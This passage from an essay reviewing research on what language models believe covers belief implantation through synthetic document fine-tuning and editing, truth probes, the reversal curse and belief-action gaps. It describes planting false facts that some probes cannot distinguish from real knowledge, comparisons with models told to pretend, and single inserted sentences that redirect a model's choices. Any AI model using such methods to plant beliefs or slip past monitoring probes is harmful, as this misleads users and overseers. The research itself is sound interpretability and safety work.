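Changing one fact has consequences for others. For instance, if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, the year might have a different length. For each falsehood, Slocum and colleagues therefore wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, and tried to get the model to accept the whole description.

The simplest way to give a model a belief is to prompt it, which leaves its weights unchanged. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

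A targeted edit changes a small part of the weights. The method they used, AlphaEdit, treats a weight matrix W in one feed-forward network as a lookup table. Suppose k is the activation for "the optimal temperature for cake baking". AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ to the matrix such that

(W + Δ)k = v and Δk′ ≈ 0

where v is an output that leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F", and k′ stands for activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The right-hand condition is there to protect the model's other knowledge. AlphaEdit can only swap one short phrase for another, so Slocum and colleagues broke each description into single sentences with a phrase to replace.

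The most laborious method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes 40,000 documents that support the falsehood, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. Llama then trains on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, learning to predict their text as it did in its original training. A tag at the start of each synthetic document helps keep the model from mentioning the falsehood in unrelated conversations.

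The falsehoods fall into four classes, from the most plausible to the least.

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never applied it |
| Events before then | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
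| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

How well document training works depends heavily on how plausible the false fact already was to the model. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the unmodified model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts in how well the training worked.

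### Does the model use the falsehood?

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with downstream tasks, questions about causal implications and rough estimates, without asking about the falsehood directly. For the cake temperature, the task might be to write code for a smart oven, and the question might concern safety rules in commercial bakeries. The estimate might be of a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens could wear out sooner. They had another model judge whether each response fitted the falsehood or the truth better, and discarded ambiguous responses.

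The prompted and document-trained models used most of the falsehoods in their work, though they used the egregious ones less. The edited models mostly did not use the falsehoods. One falsehood is that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and document-trained models both recommended it and cited the invented research. The edited model weighed the two options without mentioning that research.

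The document-trained models had seen the falsehoods only in English, but they repeated them just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Oji and colleagues found much weaker transfer from English to Persian. The difference could be due to Llama's size, about 120 times that of their model, or to training on 40,000 documents about a single fact.

The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of generality. So two models can give the same answer when asked about a fact but differ in whether they use it elsewhere, such as in making plans. A researcher who attributed a belief to both models from direct answers alone would wrongly predict how one of them plans.

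### Does the falsehood survive a challenge?

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness in three ways. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a text containing the falsehood and asked what was wrong with it. They also had a second model argue against the falsehood over four turns.

The prompted models often abandoned the falsehoods, while the document-trained models mostly kept them, except for some of the egregious ones. For example, Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment. When told to scrutinise its beliefs, the prompted model answered correctly, but the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

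The comparison between prompting and training on documents is somewhat uneven. A prompted falsehood is visible in the conversation, so the model can identify it, and the model's weights still contain the truth. A document-trained model would have to find the error in its own weights with nothing to indicate where it is. It may keep the falsehood because it has no good alternative, which isn't quite the same as being convinced. More reasoning didn't help, at least in Qwen3-32B, which reversed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

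New evidence had more effect than argument. When a search tool returned the true account, the document-trained models became much less likely to repeat the falsehood. The unmodified model stopped giving the true account just as readily when the search returned the false one, so the change is not good evidence that the trained-in belief was weak. Predicting such a model's answers requires knowing the text it has just been given as well as what it believed beforehand.

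To check whether the document-trained models were only pretending to believe the falsehoods, Slocum and colleagues compared them with a model told to pretend, in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model dropped subtle falsehoods and those about earlier events much more often than the document-trained models did. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations in which it had been told to pretend, then removed the instruction, and the falsehood disappeared. But labelling the training documents as false, without any instruction to pretend, weakened only the egregious beliefs. Whether the model is told to pretend during training therefore seems to matter more than whether the text is labelled as false.

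### One reading, two patterns of behaviour

If the probe's output is enough to predict behaviour, it should distinguish beliefs that persist from those that don't. Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions about unrelated subjects. They then applied it to questions with one true option and one that matched the implanted falsehood. They counted an implant as successful when the probe classified the falsehood as true and the truth as false.

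By this measure, prompting and document training both worked for most of the falsehoods, and the egregious ones were again the main exception. The same reading therefore accompanied two different patterns of behaviour.

| | Prompted falsehood | Document-trained falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, without a challenge | Mostly reads it as true | Mostly reads it as true |
| Tasks and estimates | Model mostly uses it | Model mostly uses it |
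| Behaviour when challenged | Model often drops it | Model mostly keeps it |
| Probe, when told to scrutinise its beliefs | Reading falls more | Reading falls less |

The probe looks better in the bottom row. When Slocum and colleagues took the reading with the challenge already in the prompt, it moved in the same direction as the behaviour, much as it did in Lampinen and colleagues' chakra conversation. The reading describes what the model treats as true in one context. How well that holds in another context depends on factors the reading doesn't capture, including how the belief was put into the model.

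Another possible explanation is that the probe tracked only the expected answer. That answer is false after a system prompt that asserts a falsehood and true again after a challenge. This explanation fits the document-trained models less well, because they had no such prompt when the researchers took the unchallenged reading.

A model can use an implanted belief in one task and reject it in another, even without being given any argument or new evidence. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter, but under a false inverse cube law it would cut the force to an eighth. A document-trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text stating the law and asked for a critique, it identified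 the law as false.

There may be no good answer to whether the model really believes the false law. The case fits Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between believing, and attributing a belief would be more useful if we specified which kind of task it covers. When asked to critique text, models also caught more of their own falsehoods if the researchers attributed the text to a different model than if they told the models they had written it.

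### A stricter probe

A standard probe tests whether a model's activations for an implanted falsehood broadly resemble those for a true statement. Slocum and colleagues also wanted to know whether anything in the activations could still identify it as false. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 true facts in one model, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted true facts matter because, without them, the probe could succeed by recognising anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

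This probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data end and three of the five about earlier events. When Slocum and colleagues left out the implanted true facts, it caught more of the falsehoods about earlier events, so document training leaves a trace of its own.

They describe the falsehoods that escaped detection as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which is a little strong. The direction that separates truth from falsehood on 59 subjects doesn't work on the remaining one, but that falsehood might still have a distinguishing feature that the others lack. It is also unsurprising that later events escaped, since the model had learned nothing that contradicted them.

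The falsehoods that the probe detected are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into components. Some respond to conspiracy theories and other false claims, and one to hypothetical scenarios, which would suggest disbelief. But others respond to what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly detect that a fact was presented as unexpected. People can remember being surprised by something and still believe it. As Slocum and colleagues say, the probe's ability to distinguish implanted facts from true ones doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted ones.

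They ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B to save computing power, while most of the behavioural results come from the 70B model. In other experiments, larger models held implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, but those experiments measured the models' answers, so they don't show that the stricter probe would miss the same falsehoods in a larger model.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Targeted editing did badly in nearly every test, and giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact didn't reliably help. The falsehoods were hard to implant with a method designed to swap one phrase for another. Slocum and colleagues also identify a problem with the encoding. The activation at the subject's last word carries information about all the words before it, so if the sentence used for the edit is long, the new answer becomes attached more to that sentence than to its subject. The model can't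 connect the edited facts into a coherent story if the sentence is short.

AlphaEdit uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing is a kind of patching that looks for the place where restoring the original activations brings back the right answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing results in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. They could often override a fact by editing layers where tracing had not detected it.

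In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues suggest that how well an edit holds up depends on how researchers locate the fact in the model. They compared methods that look for components with a large effect on the output with one that looks for components that retrieve facts about a subject. Edits to the retrieval components held up better when the format of the question changed.

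These findings are compatible. Later layers can use an answer wherever an edit inserts it, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model kept the original fact. Likewise, finding a belief with a probe or by patching doesn't show that the same place is the right one to edit.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The Eiffel Tower edit that Chalmers discusses worked when a prompt started with the tower, but not when it started with Rome. Ordinary training can have the same one-way effect. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

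| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. This was still true when its training included other facts in both orders, to show that such facts are reversible.

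Berglund and colleagues also found signs of this in GPT-4's answers about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. These models are now old, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The result is also limited to facts learned in training. GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt.

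A fair test of reversal needs a proper inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce one. "Paris is in France" implies "France contains Paris" but not "France is in Paris", so a model that doesn't infer the latter is correct.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse partly to the training objective. When a text gives a name before its description, a model trained to predict each word from the earlier ones learns to produce the description from the name, or P(B | A). It is not trained to produce the name from the description, or P(A | B), unless some other text puts the description first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, add that many facts are so rare in text that even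 training on the whole internet would not solve the problem. They propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. For the same amount of computing, this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

Another remedy is to hide words during training and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with a model that can read in both directions and with an ordinary next-word model, which sees the sentence with some words hidden and then writes it out in full. They trained the models on the test facts in one order only and asked about them in the other. Models trained the ordinary way scored close to zero.

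| Facts | Model that reads both ways | Next-word model with hidden words | Same methods, but never hiding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows that neither method works unless the model sometimes has to predict A from B. (The other two columns aren't a fair contest between the methods, because in the lower two rows they used different models of very different sizes.)

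Even when the model could answer in both directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of a single underlying fact. Just before the model gave the missing name, its activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The researchers also tested whether the model derived "B is A" from "A is B" by a fixed operation, in which case subtracting one activation from the other should leave a recognisable pattern. In the next-word model, a linear classifier couldn't tell these differences from those between two unrelated facts. In the model that reads both ways, the classifier mainly confused them with differences between two facts about the same subject.

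They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, though they can't rule out a non-linear link between them. The distances alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the model is about to output B in one case and A in the other, so the activations would differ even if both answers came from one record. The failure to find a consistent step is stronger evidence, as is the model's need for training in each direction.

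Whether to call this one belief or two depends on the account of belief. A dispositionalist could say that a model which answers in only one direction has part of the pattern that makes up the belief. To be useful for prediction, the attribution should specify the direction, just as it may need to specify the language. Without the direction, "The model believes that Daphne Barrington directed the film" would suggest that the model can answer when asked who the director was.

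A truth probe might miss this problem. Suppose a researcher shows the model "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" and applies the probe at the end. With the name in the prompt, the model could retrieve what it learned about her and compare this with the earlier words. The probe might correctly indicate that the model treats the statement as true, even though the model couldn't name the director when given only the title. None of these experiments on reversal includes a truth probe, so this remains a prediction.

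### From described worlds to money

*Social Priors* comes closer to connecting an implanted belief, a probe and a decision. It trains copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents that give different accounts of why people use AI assistants. In the "prosocial" account most users want to help others, and in the "antisocial" account most want to exploit them. In each copy, the account it was trained on scores as more true on the truth direction than the rival accounts do.

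The copies also played a trust game, in which the model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The game triples that amount, and the other player may send some back. With no information about the other player's past behaviour, the antisocial copies sent less to people than the prosocial ones did, as their readings would suggest. The antisocial copies' distrust was specific to people. After seeing a record of exploitative behaviour, they sent $0.08 to a person but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

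But *Social Priors* reports the readings and the payments separately, and doesn't test whether one predicts the other. The averages point in the same direction when the two trained groups are compared with each other, and less clearly otherwise. With no record to go on, the antisocial copies sent more than the original model, which had never learned that users are exploitative. (In a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, they sent less than the original, as one would expect.)

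The way the researchers wrote the antisocial documents also made a difference. They wrote another set without descriptions of how AI assistants behave. When either set made up 1% of the training text, the copies endorsed the antisocial account in 64.4% of answers. But they sent a stranger an average of $4.38 after training on one set and $5.41 after training on the other. There were three training runs for each set, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

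Even the models' own forecasts did not reliably predict how much they would send. After ten exchanges in which a user of AI assistants was generous, the antisocial and prosocial copies both forecast a return of about $15 if they sent the full $10. But the prosocial copies sent about $8.60, while the antisocial copies sent $3.70.

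## When the reading is accurate, does the model act on it?

The copies of Qwen3-32B that forecast the same return but sent different amounts may have valued the outcomes differently, so they weren't necessarily inconsistent. To say that a model failed to act on a belief, we also need an estimate of how much it values each outcome.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) decode a probability for each possible state of the world from a model's activations, infer the model's values from its choices, and use those values to calculate the loss from each action.

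### The cost of acting against a belief

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to one state and 0.3 to another, and has to choose between two actions, L and R.

| | First state (0.7) | Second state (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action L | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Action R | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Best action in each state | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

If the model chooses R, its expected regret is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, compared with a player who always knows the state. This regret has two parts. The model could have expected 0.7 by choosing L, so 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 is the belief-action gap. The remaining 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 is the value of knowing the state, which no choice could have recovered without more information. In general, where E is the average over states weighted by the decoded belief and V(s, a) is the value of action a in state s,

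- regret = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − E[V(s, chosen action)]
- gap = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, chosen action)]
- value of knowing = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

and the regret is the sum of the other two. The gap doesn't depend on which state turns out to be real. In the first state, R earns nothing and looks like a blunder, but given the belief it was nearly as good a choice as L.

### A grid with a key and a door

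Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. The model has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The grid has 39 squares it can stand on and 142 possible states, counting its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. At each step the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the model has the key, but leaves out earlier moves. The model reasons in writing, then moves left, right, up or down. The data cover 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

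Separate probes decode the position, the key and the door from the activations, and together they give a probability for each of the 142 states. Okcu and colleagues took one reading at the last three tokens of the prompt and another at the last three tokens of the reasoning. To pair the earlier reading with an action, they made the model move without reasoning.

They inferred the values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the preferences that would explain them. Each state gets a value g, a weighted sum of the numbers in its average activation. The chance of a move a from state s is then

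P(a) = exp[g(state after a)] / Σ exp[g(state after a′)]

where the sum covers all four moves a′. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the model's actual moves most probable. It did this separately for the moves made with and without reasoning.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door read correctly, in new states | 100% and 100% | 89.5% and 88.6% |
| Exact position read correctly, in new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
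| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Moves predicted by the inferred values, in new states | 29.2% | 45.2% |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though that belief had become less precise. The same was true in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning. So the better moves after reasoning don't seem to come from a more precise belief about the grid, at least as the probes measure it.

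The probes may measure it badly, though. The prompt shows the whole grid, so the model has little reason to be unsure where it is. In 15 of the states, Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly which neighbouring squares were blocked, and it was right every time. Probes for the same facts were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Much of the "value of knowing the state" may therefore reflect a more accurate probe rather than a better-informed model. The fall in precision also applies only to the last three tokens of the reasoning. By then the model has usually chosen a move, and it can still use position information from earlier tokens through attention.

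The inferred values are a bigger weakness. They predict 29.2% of moves, and random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time, so they barely describe the model's preferences. Always guessing the most common move might do as well, because the moves made without reasoning were very unevenly distributed.

If the probes identified the state with certainty, the gap would be the regret of the model's move according to its inferred values. Fitting selects values that make the model's moves look sensible, so any remaining gap comes from moves the values fail to explain. Values that fit badly will produce a larger gap even if the model uses its beliefs perfectly. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 while the values became better at predicting moves, so some of the fall, and perhaps most of it, could come from the better fit.

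A difference in scale between the two sets of values is less of a concern, because doubling every value would double both the gap and the regret, leaving their ratio unchanged. That ratio fell from 69% to 46%. Using the same values in both conditions, such as the distance to the goal, would give a cleaner comparison, but it would assume that the model acts to reach the goal.

The method can recover sensible values when the moves are sensible. In a separate grid with four rooms, it used the same activations to predict 45.4% of the model's own moves and 96.0% of the moves a perfect planner would make. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank moves well, but the model often doesn't follow that ranking.

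Okcu and colleagues also give more direct evidence that doesn't rely on the inferred values. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall but correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These cases show that this happens, but three are too few to estimate how often.

They also interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which move the model preferred. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled on one, typically about halfway through the reasoning. For 46 decisions, they also asked at each point whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, whether the model had the key and whether the door was open. In these decisions the preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Correcting a mistake about its surroundings therefore doesn't explain most of the model's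 changes of mind. But the questions didn't cover the route to the goal, and the model's beliefs about the route may well have changed.

### Reasoning text and activation edits

A model that reasons in writing can carry information in two encodings, the text it has written and the activations it computes. Okcu and colleagues intervened on both. For the text, they took the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from one decision and put it after the prompt from another, where the model had chosen a different move. They then made the model move immediately. At all three lengths, the move that matched the borrowed reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, while the move that matched the grid in the prompt got 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning made very little difference.

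Adding a single sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning often changed its move. The sentence claimed that "the correct move here is" the model's current second choice. The model switched to that move every time if it had so far given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 0.95 or more. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in 9.6% of cases.

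The activation edits covered up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning. From these tokens, a non-linear probe could predict how settled the model's choice of move was with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the length of the reasoning. When a direction associated with a particular move was added to the activations, the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random direction. Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens with those from a run that favoured another move produced that move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

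Text can affect the model's next move only through the activations it produces, so the experiment doesn't show that the belief the model acts on is in the text and that the activations only reflect it. Borrowed reasoning changes activations at every layer and at hundreds of tokens. The edits changed at most 12 tokens and left the original reasoning in place, where the model could still attend to it.

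The two interventions also changed different things. The added sentence names a move, so it works more like an instruction than new information about the grid. The probe at the edited tokens measures how decided the model is, which isn't a belief about the grid either. The edits therefore can't show whether the model uses its beliefs about its position, the key or the door. As Okcu and colleagues say, the results show only that these particular edits don't reliably control the move.

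The borrowed reasoning cut at 10% is probably the closest thing to a change of belief. Most reasoning hadn't mentioned a candidate move by that point, and about two thirds of the sentences in the early part describe the grid. If that text redirects the model, it may well do so by giving the model a false idea of where it is. A fair comparison of the two encodings would give the model the same false belief in both forms. For example, a researcher could write "the door is already open" in the reasoning in one run, change only what the door probe reads in another, and see whether the model heads for the door without the key in each.

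### Good estimates and bad moves

The grid study decoded only facts about the state, so it had to infer values. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the value of each available action in the activations. They tested gpt-oss-20b and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in two environments.

In the first environment, the model crosses a 5 × 5 grid in which it can see only the four squares next to it. The prompt lists everything it has seen so far. A linear probe recovered all 25 squares of the known map correctly in 72 to 80% of cases. The value of a move is minus the length of the shortest path to the goal after making it, treating unseen squares as free. The second environment is WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the model has to buy a product that matches a description. The value of clicking on a product is the average final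 reward over 40 runs in which the model clicks on it and then continues as usual.

Luo and colleagues trained linear probes to rank the actions by value before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often the probe and the model picked the best action.

| Environment | Model | Probe right | Model right | Probe right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5 7B | 98% | 41% | 58% |
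| Grid | gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 62% | 38% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5 32B | 98% | 64% | 34% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 49% | 44% |
| WebShop | gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 55% | 40% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The opposite mismatch, where the model was right and the probe was wrong, was very rare in the grid and happened about 10% of the time in WebShop.

The grid result probably doesn't come from the probe alone. The probe also did well where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it wasn't just measuring the straight distance to the goal. A linear probe can't search a map for the shortest path, so the model must have computed much of the answer. The WebShop figures are less impressive because they count every inferior click as an error, even when two products had almost the same average reward. Many of these errors may have lost very little reward. The belief-action gap is better in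 this respect because it weights each error by the reward lost.

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on these values. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had weak and inconsistent effects. Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, uses activation changes that the model itself produces when the prompt changes. In the grid, they ran pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was marked as free or blocked. They then fitted a linear map from the differences in decoded values to the differences in activations. To favour a move, they added the activation change that this map associates with a higher value for that move.

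In the later layers, this shifted the models' preferences much more consistently than the probe's direction did, and neither random nor shuffled versions of it had the same effect. Applied throughout an attempt, it raised the share of 100 new maps on which the small Qwen model reached the goal from 14% to 30%. The large one went from 59% to 68% and gpt-oss-20b from 58% to 64%. Rewards in WebShop also rose for all three models. (Part of the improvement in the grid may come from a filter that replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move according to the probe.)

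A direction that reads a property well may be poor at changing it, as in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment. Failure to steer the model along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The pairs of prompts also differ in a belief about whether a square is blocked, so Natural Value Transport may work partly by changing what the model believes about the map.

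### Playing against an opponent

In the grids, everything the model needed to know was in the prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested beliefs that a model has to infer. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round. The prompt lists the payoffs and all the past moves, but not the fixed probability that the opponent plays A. The paper also used a three-player poker game and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b.

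For four of the five hidden facts tested, probes on the activations just before the move gave better estimates than the models did when asked. These four included the opponent's strategy, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues had no trained probe for it and instead compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words.

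Always choosing the best response to the decoded belief about the opponent would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the A-or-B games. For Llama, this strategy would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement from random to optimal play.

The 95% figure is less damning than it sounds because the comparison is with the model's probabilities for A and B. Even a player who picks the better action 99% of the time would earn slightly more by always picking it. However, the conclusion also held when Sobotka and colleagues had the model always take its most probable action, and the 34.4% figure shows that the shortfall was large.

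It is less certain that the decoded estimate was the model's belief. A linear predictor given only the payoffs and past moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, so the probe might be computing its estimate from past moves recorded in the activations. The probe did better than this predictor at identifying the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, where the predictor was no better than chance, but the payoff comparison doesn't use either. The models' own statements are stronger evidence. When a model was asked for the opponent's strategy, the best response to its answer also earned more than its actual play, and in that case the model had made the estimate itself.

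Llama's preference for the letter A explains part of the shortfall. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the order of the options. An observer who knew about this preference could predict Llama's moves better than one who assumed it would act on its beliefs, much as with the weaker models' tendency not to bet.

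Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards a belief by adding the probe's weights to the activations, then compared the resulting play with how the model played when that belief was actually true. In the A-or-B games, steering brought the two closer together in around 70% of trials (chance would be 50%). It did no better than chance for gpt-oss-20b in poker or for any model in The Chameleon. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more than steering did and reduced the preference for A, but it didn't reliably increase their payoffs. So even when a belief clearly influences a model's action, it may influence it in the wrong way.

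One objection is that the probe's direction may be only part of a richer representation that the model acts on. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the payoff comparison involves no intervention, so it holds whatever the model uses internally. That reply is enough to defend the claim that the model fails to use good information, but it doesn't establish that the model has a belief and fails to act on it. On a functionalist account, information that never influences action may not be a belief.

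The shortfall also seems to shrink in more capable models. In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, came close to the best response to its own stated beliefs. Switching to the best response would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three actions.

### When the stronger belief wins

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, found a much closer link between readings and behaviour. They gave models questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might say that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, then ask for the capital. The models reasoned freely before giving a final answer. A second task asked which of two people or things a pronoun referred to. The main results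 were for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and results for the much smaller Qwen3 4B were similar.

Their measure, belief dominance, works as follows:

1. Record the activations at every token of the reasoning, in a range of layers.
2. Patch each activation into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x".
3. Let the model continue from there, and check whether it mentions Paris or New York.
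4. Calculate the share of activations that produce each answer, leaving out tokens that produce neither, and subtract one share from the other.

If 60% of the activations produce a mention of Paris and 20% produce a mention of New York, Paris leads by 0.4. With no false claim in the prompt, the true answer had a median lead of 0.61 in Llama and 0.45 in Gemma. After a plain assertion of the false answer, the true answer's lead fell to 0.21 in Llama, and in Gemma the false answer led by 0.35.

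The answer with the higher dominance was the model's final answer in 90% of cases. Counting how often the reasoning mentioned each answer predicted the final answer in 72.8% of cases, and another common method, which converts activations from the middle of the network directly into word probabilities, did so in 73.6%.

To test whether dominance affects the decision, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that encoded the answer the model had rejected. They added it to the activations at every tenth token for the rest of the reasoning. The model's preference moved towards the rejected answer in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer. With a slightly stronger intervention, the final answer changed in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they added random noise. It still changed in 19% of cases when they forced the model to write the same reasoning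 as before, so the activations influenced the answer even when the text stayed the same.

This is good evidence that the model uses what the measure detects, but the measure doesn't show whether the model takes anything to be true. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept that is active in the model and guides its response, so an activation that leads to "not Paris" counts in favour of Paris. Such cases made up only 0.23% of the texts, but most of the texts only described Paris without offering it as the answer. The measure is thus closer to the list of active concepts that Chalmers finds insufficient for attributing a belief. The concept of New York could also be active because the model has decided to defer to the encyclopedia, while still taking Paris to be the capital.

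### Why the results differ

One reason is that the tasks differ. When asked for the capital of France, a model that believes it is Paris only has to output "Paris". In the grids and games, it has to combine a belief with a goal and work out which action follows, and the belief can fail to guide the action at that step. Without that step, the capital-city task resembles the least demanding test of a reading, which checks whether the reading matches the model's answer to the same question.

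The studies also differ in how much the model could reason. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues averaged their readings over all of the model's reasoning, by the end of which its choice is largely settled. The shopping and A-or-B studies took their readings before the model had written anything, and mostly tested models that had to act immediately. A model that represents a map but needs several steps of reasoning to turn it into a route will appear to ignore the map if it has to act immediately.

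The measures also favour different results. A probe trained on the true state or the best action will tend to overstate the gap between belief and action, because it finds whatever correct information the activations contain, whether or not the model uses it. Every mistake by the model then looks like a failure to act on a correct belief. Belief dominance will tend to understate the gap. It involves no training on the truth and compares the two possible answers during the reasoning that leads up to one of them, so it is more likely to pick up the answer the model is about to give.

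The effects of the interventions are closer than the headline figures suggest, because the studies count success differently.

| Study | Edit | What counts as success | With the edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okcu and colleagues | Add a direction for a move | The model chooses that move | 3.6% | 3.6% (random direction) |
| Okcu and colleagues | Replace up to 12 activations | The model chooses the other run's move | 20.8% | |
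| Sobotka and colleagues | Add the probe's weights, A-or-B games | Play moves closer to the target | About 70% | 50% (chance) |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Add an activation for the rejected answer | Preference moves towards it | 66.7–85.4% | 50% (chance) |
| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | The same, slightly stronger | The answer changes | 28% | 4.6% (noise) |

Shifting a preference is much easier than changing a choice. Of the edits that had to change a choice, replacing 12 activations in the grid did nearly as well as repeatedly adding an activation in the capital-city task, even though the grid has four options and the capital-city task has only two main ones. The 70% in the A-or-B games is within the range for shifts in preference.

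An edit's effect on the model's choices seems to depend more on where the edit came from than on which study tested it. Edits using activations the model had produced itself, in another run or at another point in its reasoning, changed its choices fairly often, and so did edits learned from pairs of prompts. Directions fitted to separate one label from another had much less effect, even when a probe could read the same property almost perfectly.

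## Must a belief have a single internal encoding?

The activations that go with a statement depend on its wording, its language, the conversation around it and what the model has to do with it. One could take this as a reason to deny that the model has a belief at all:

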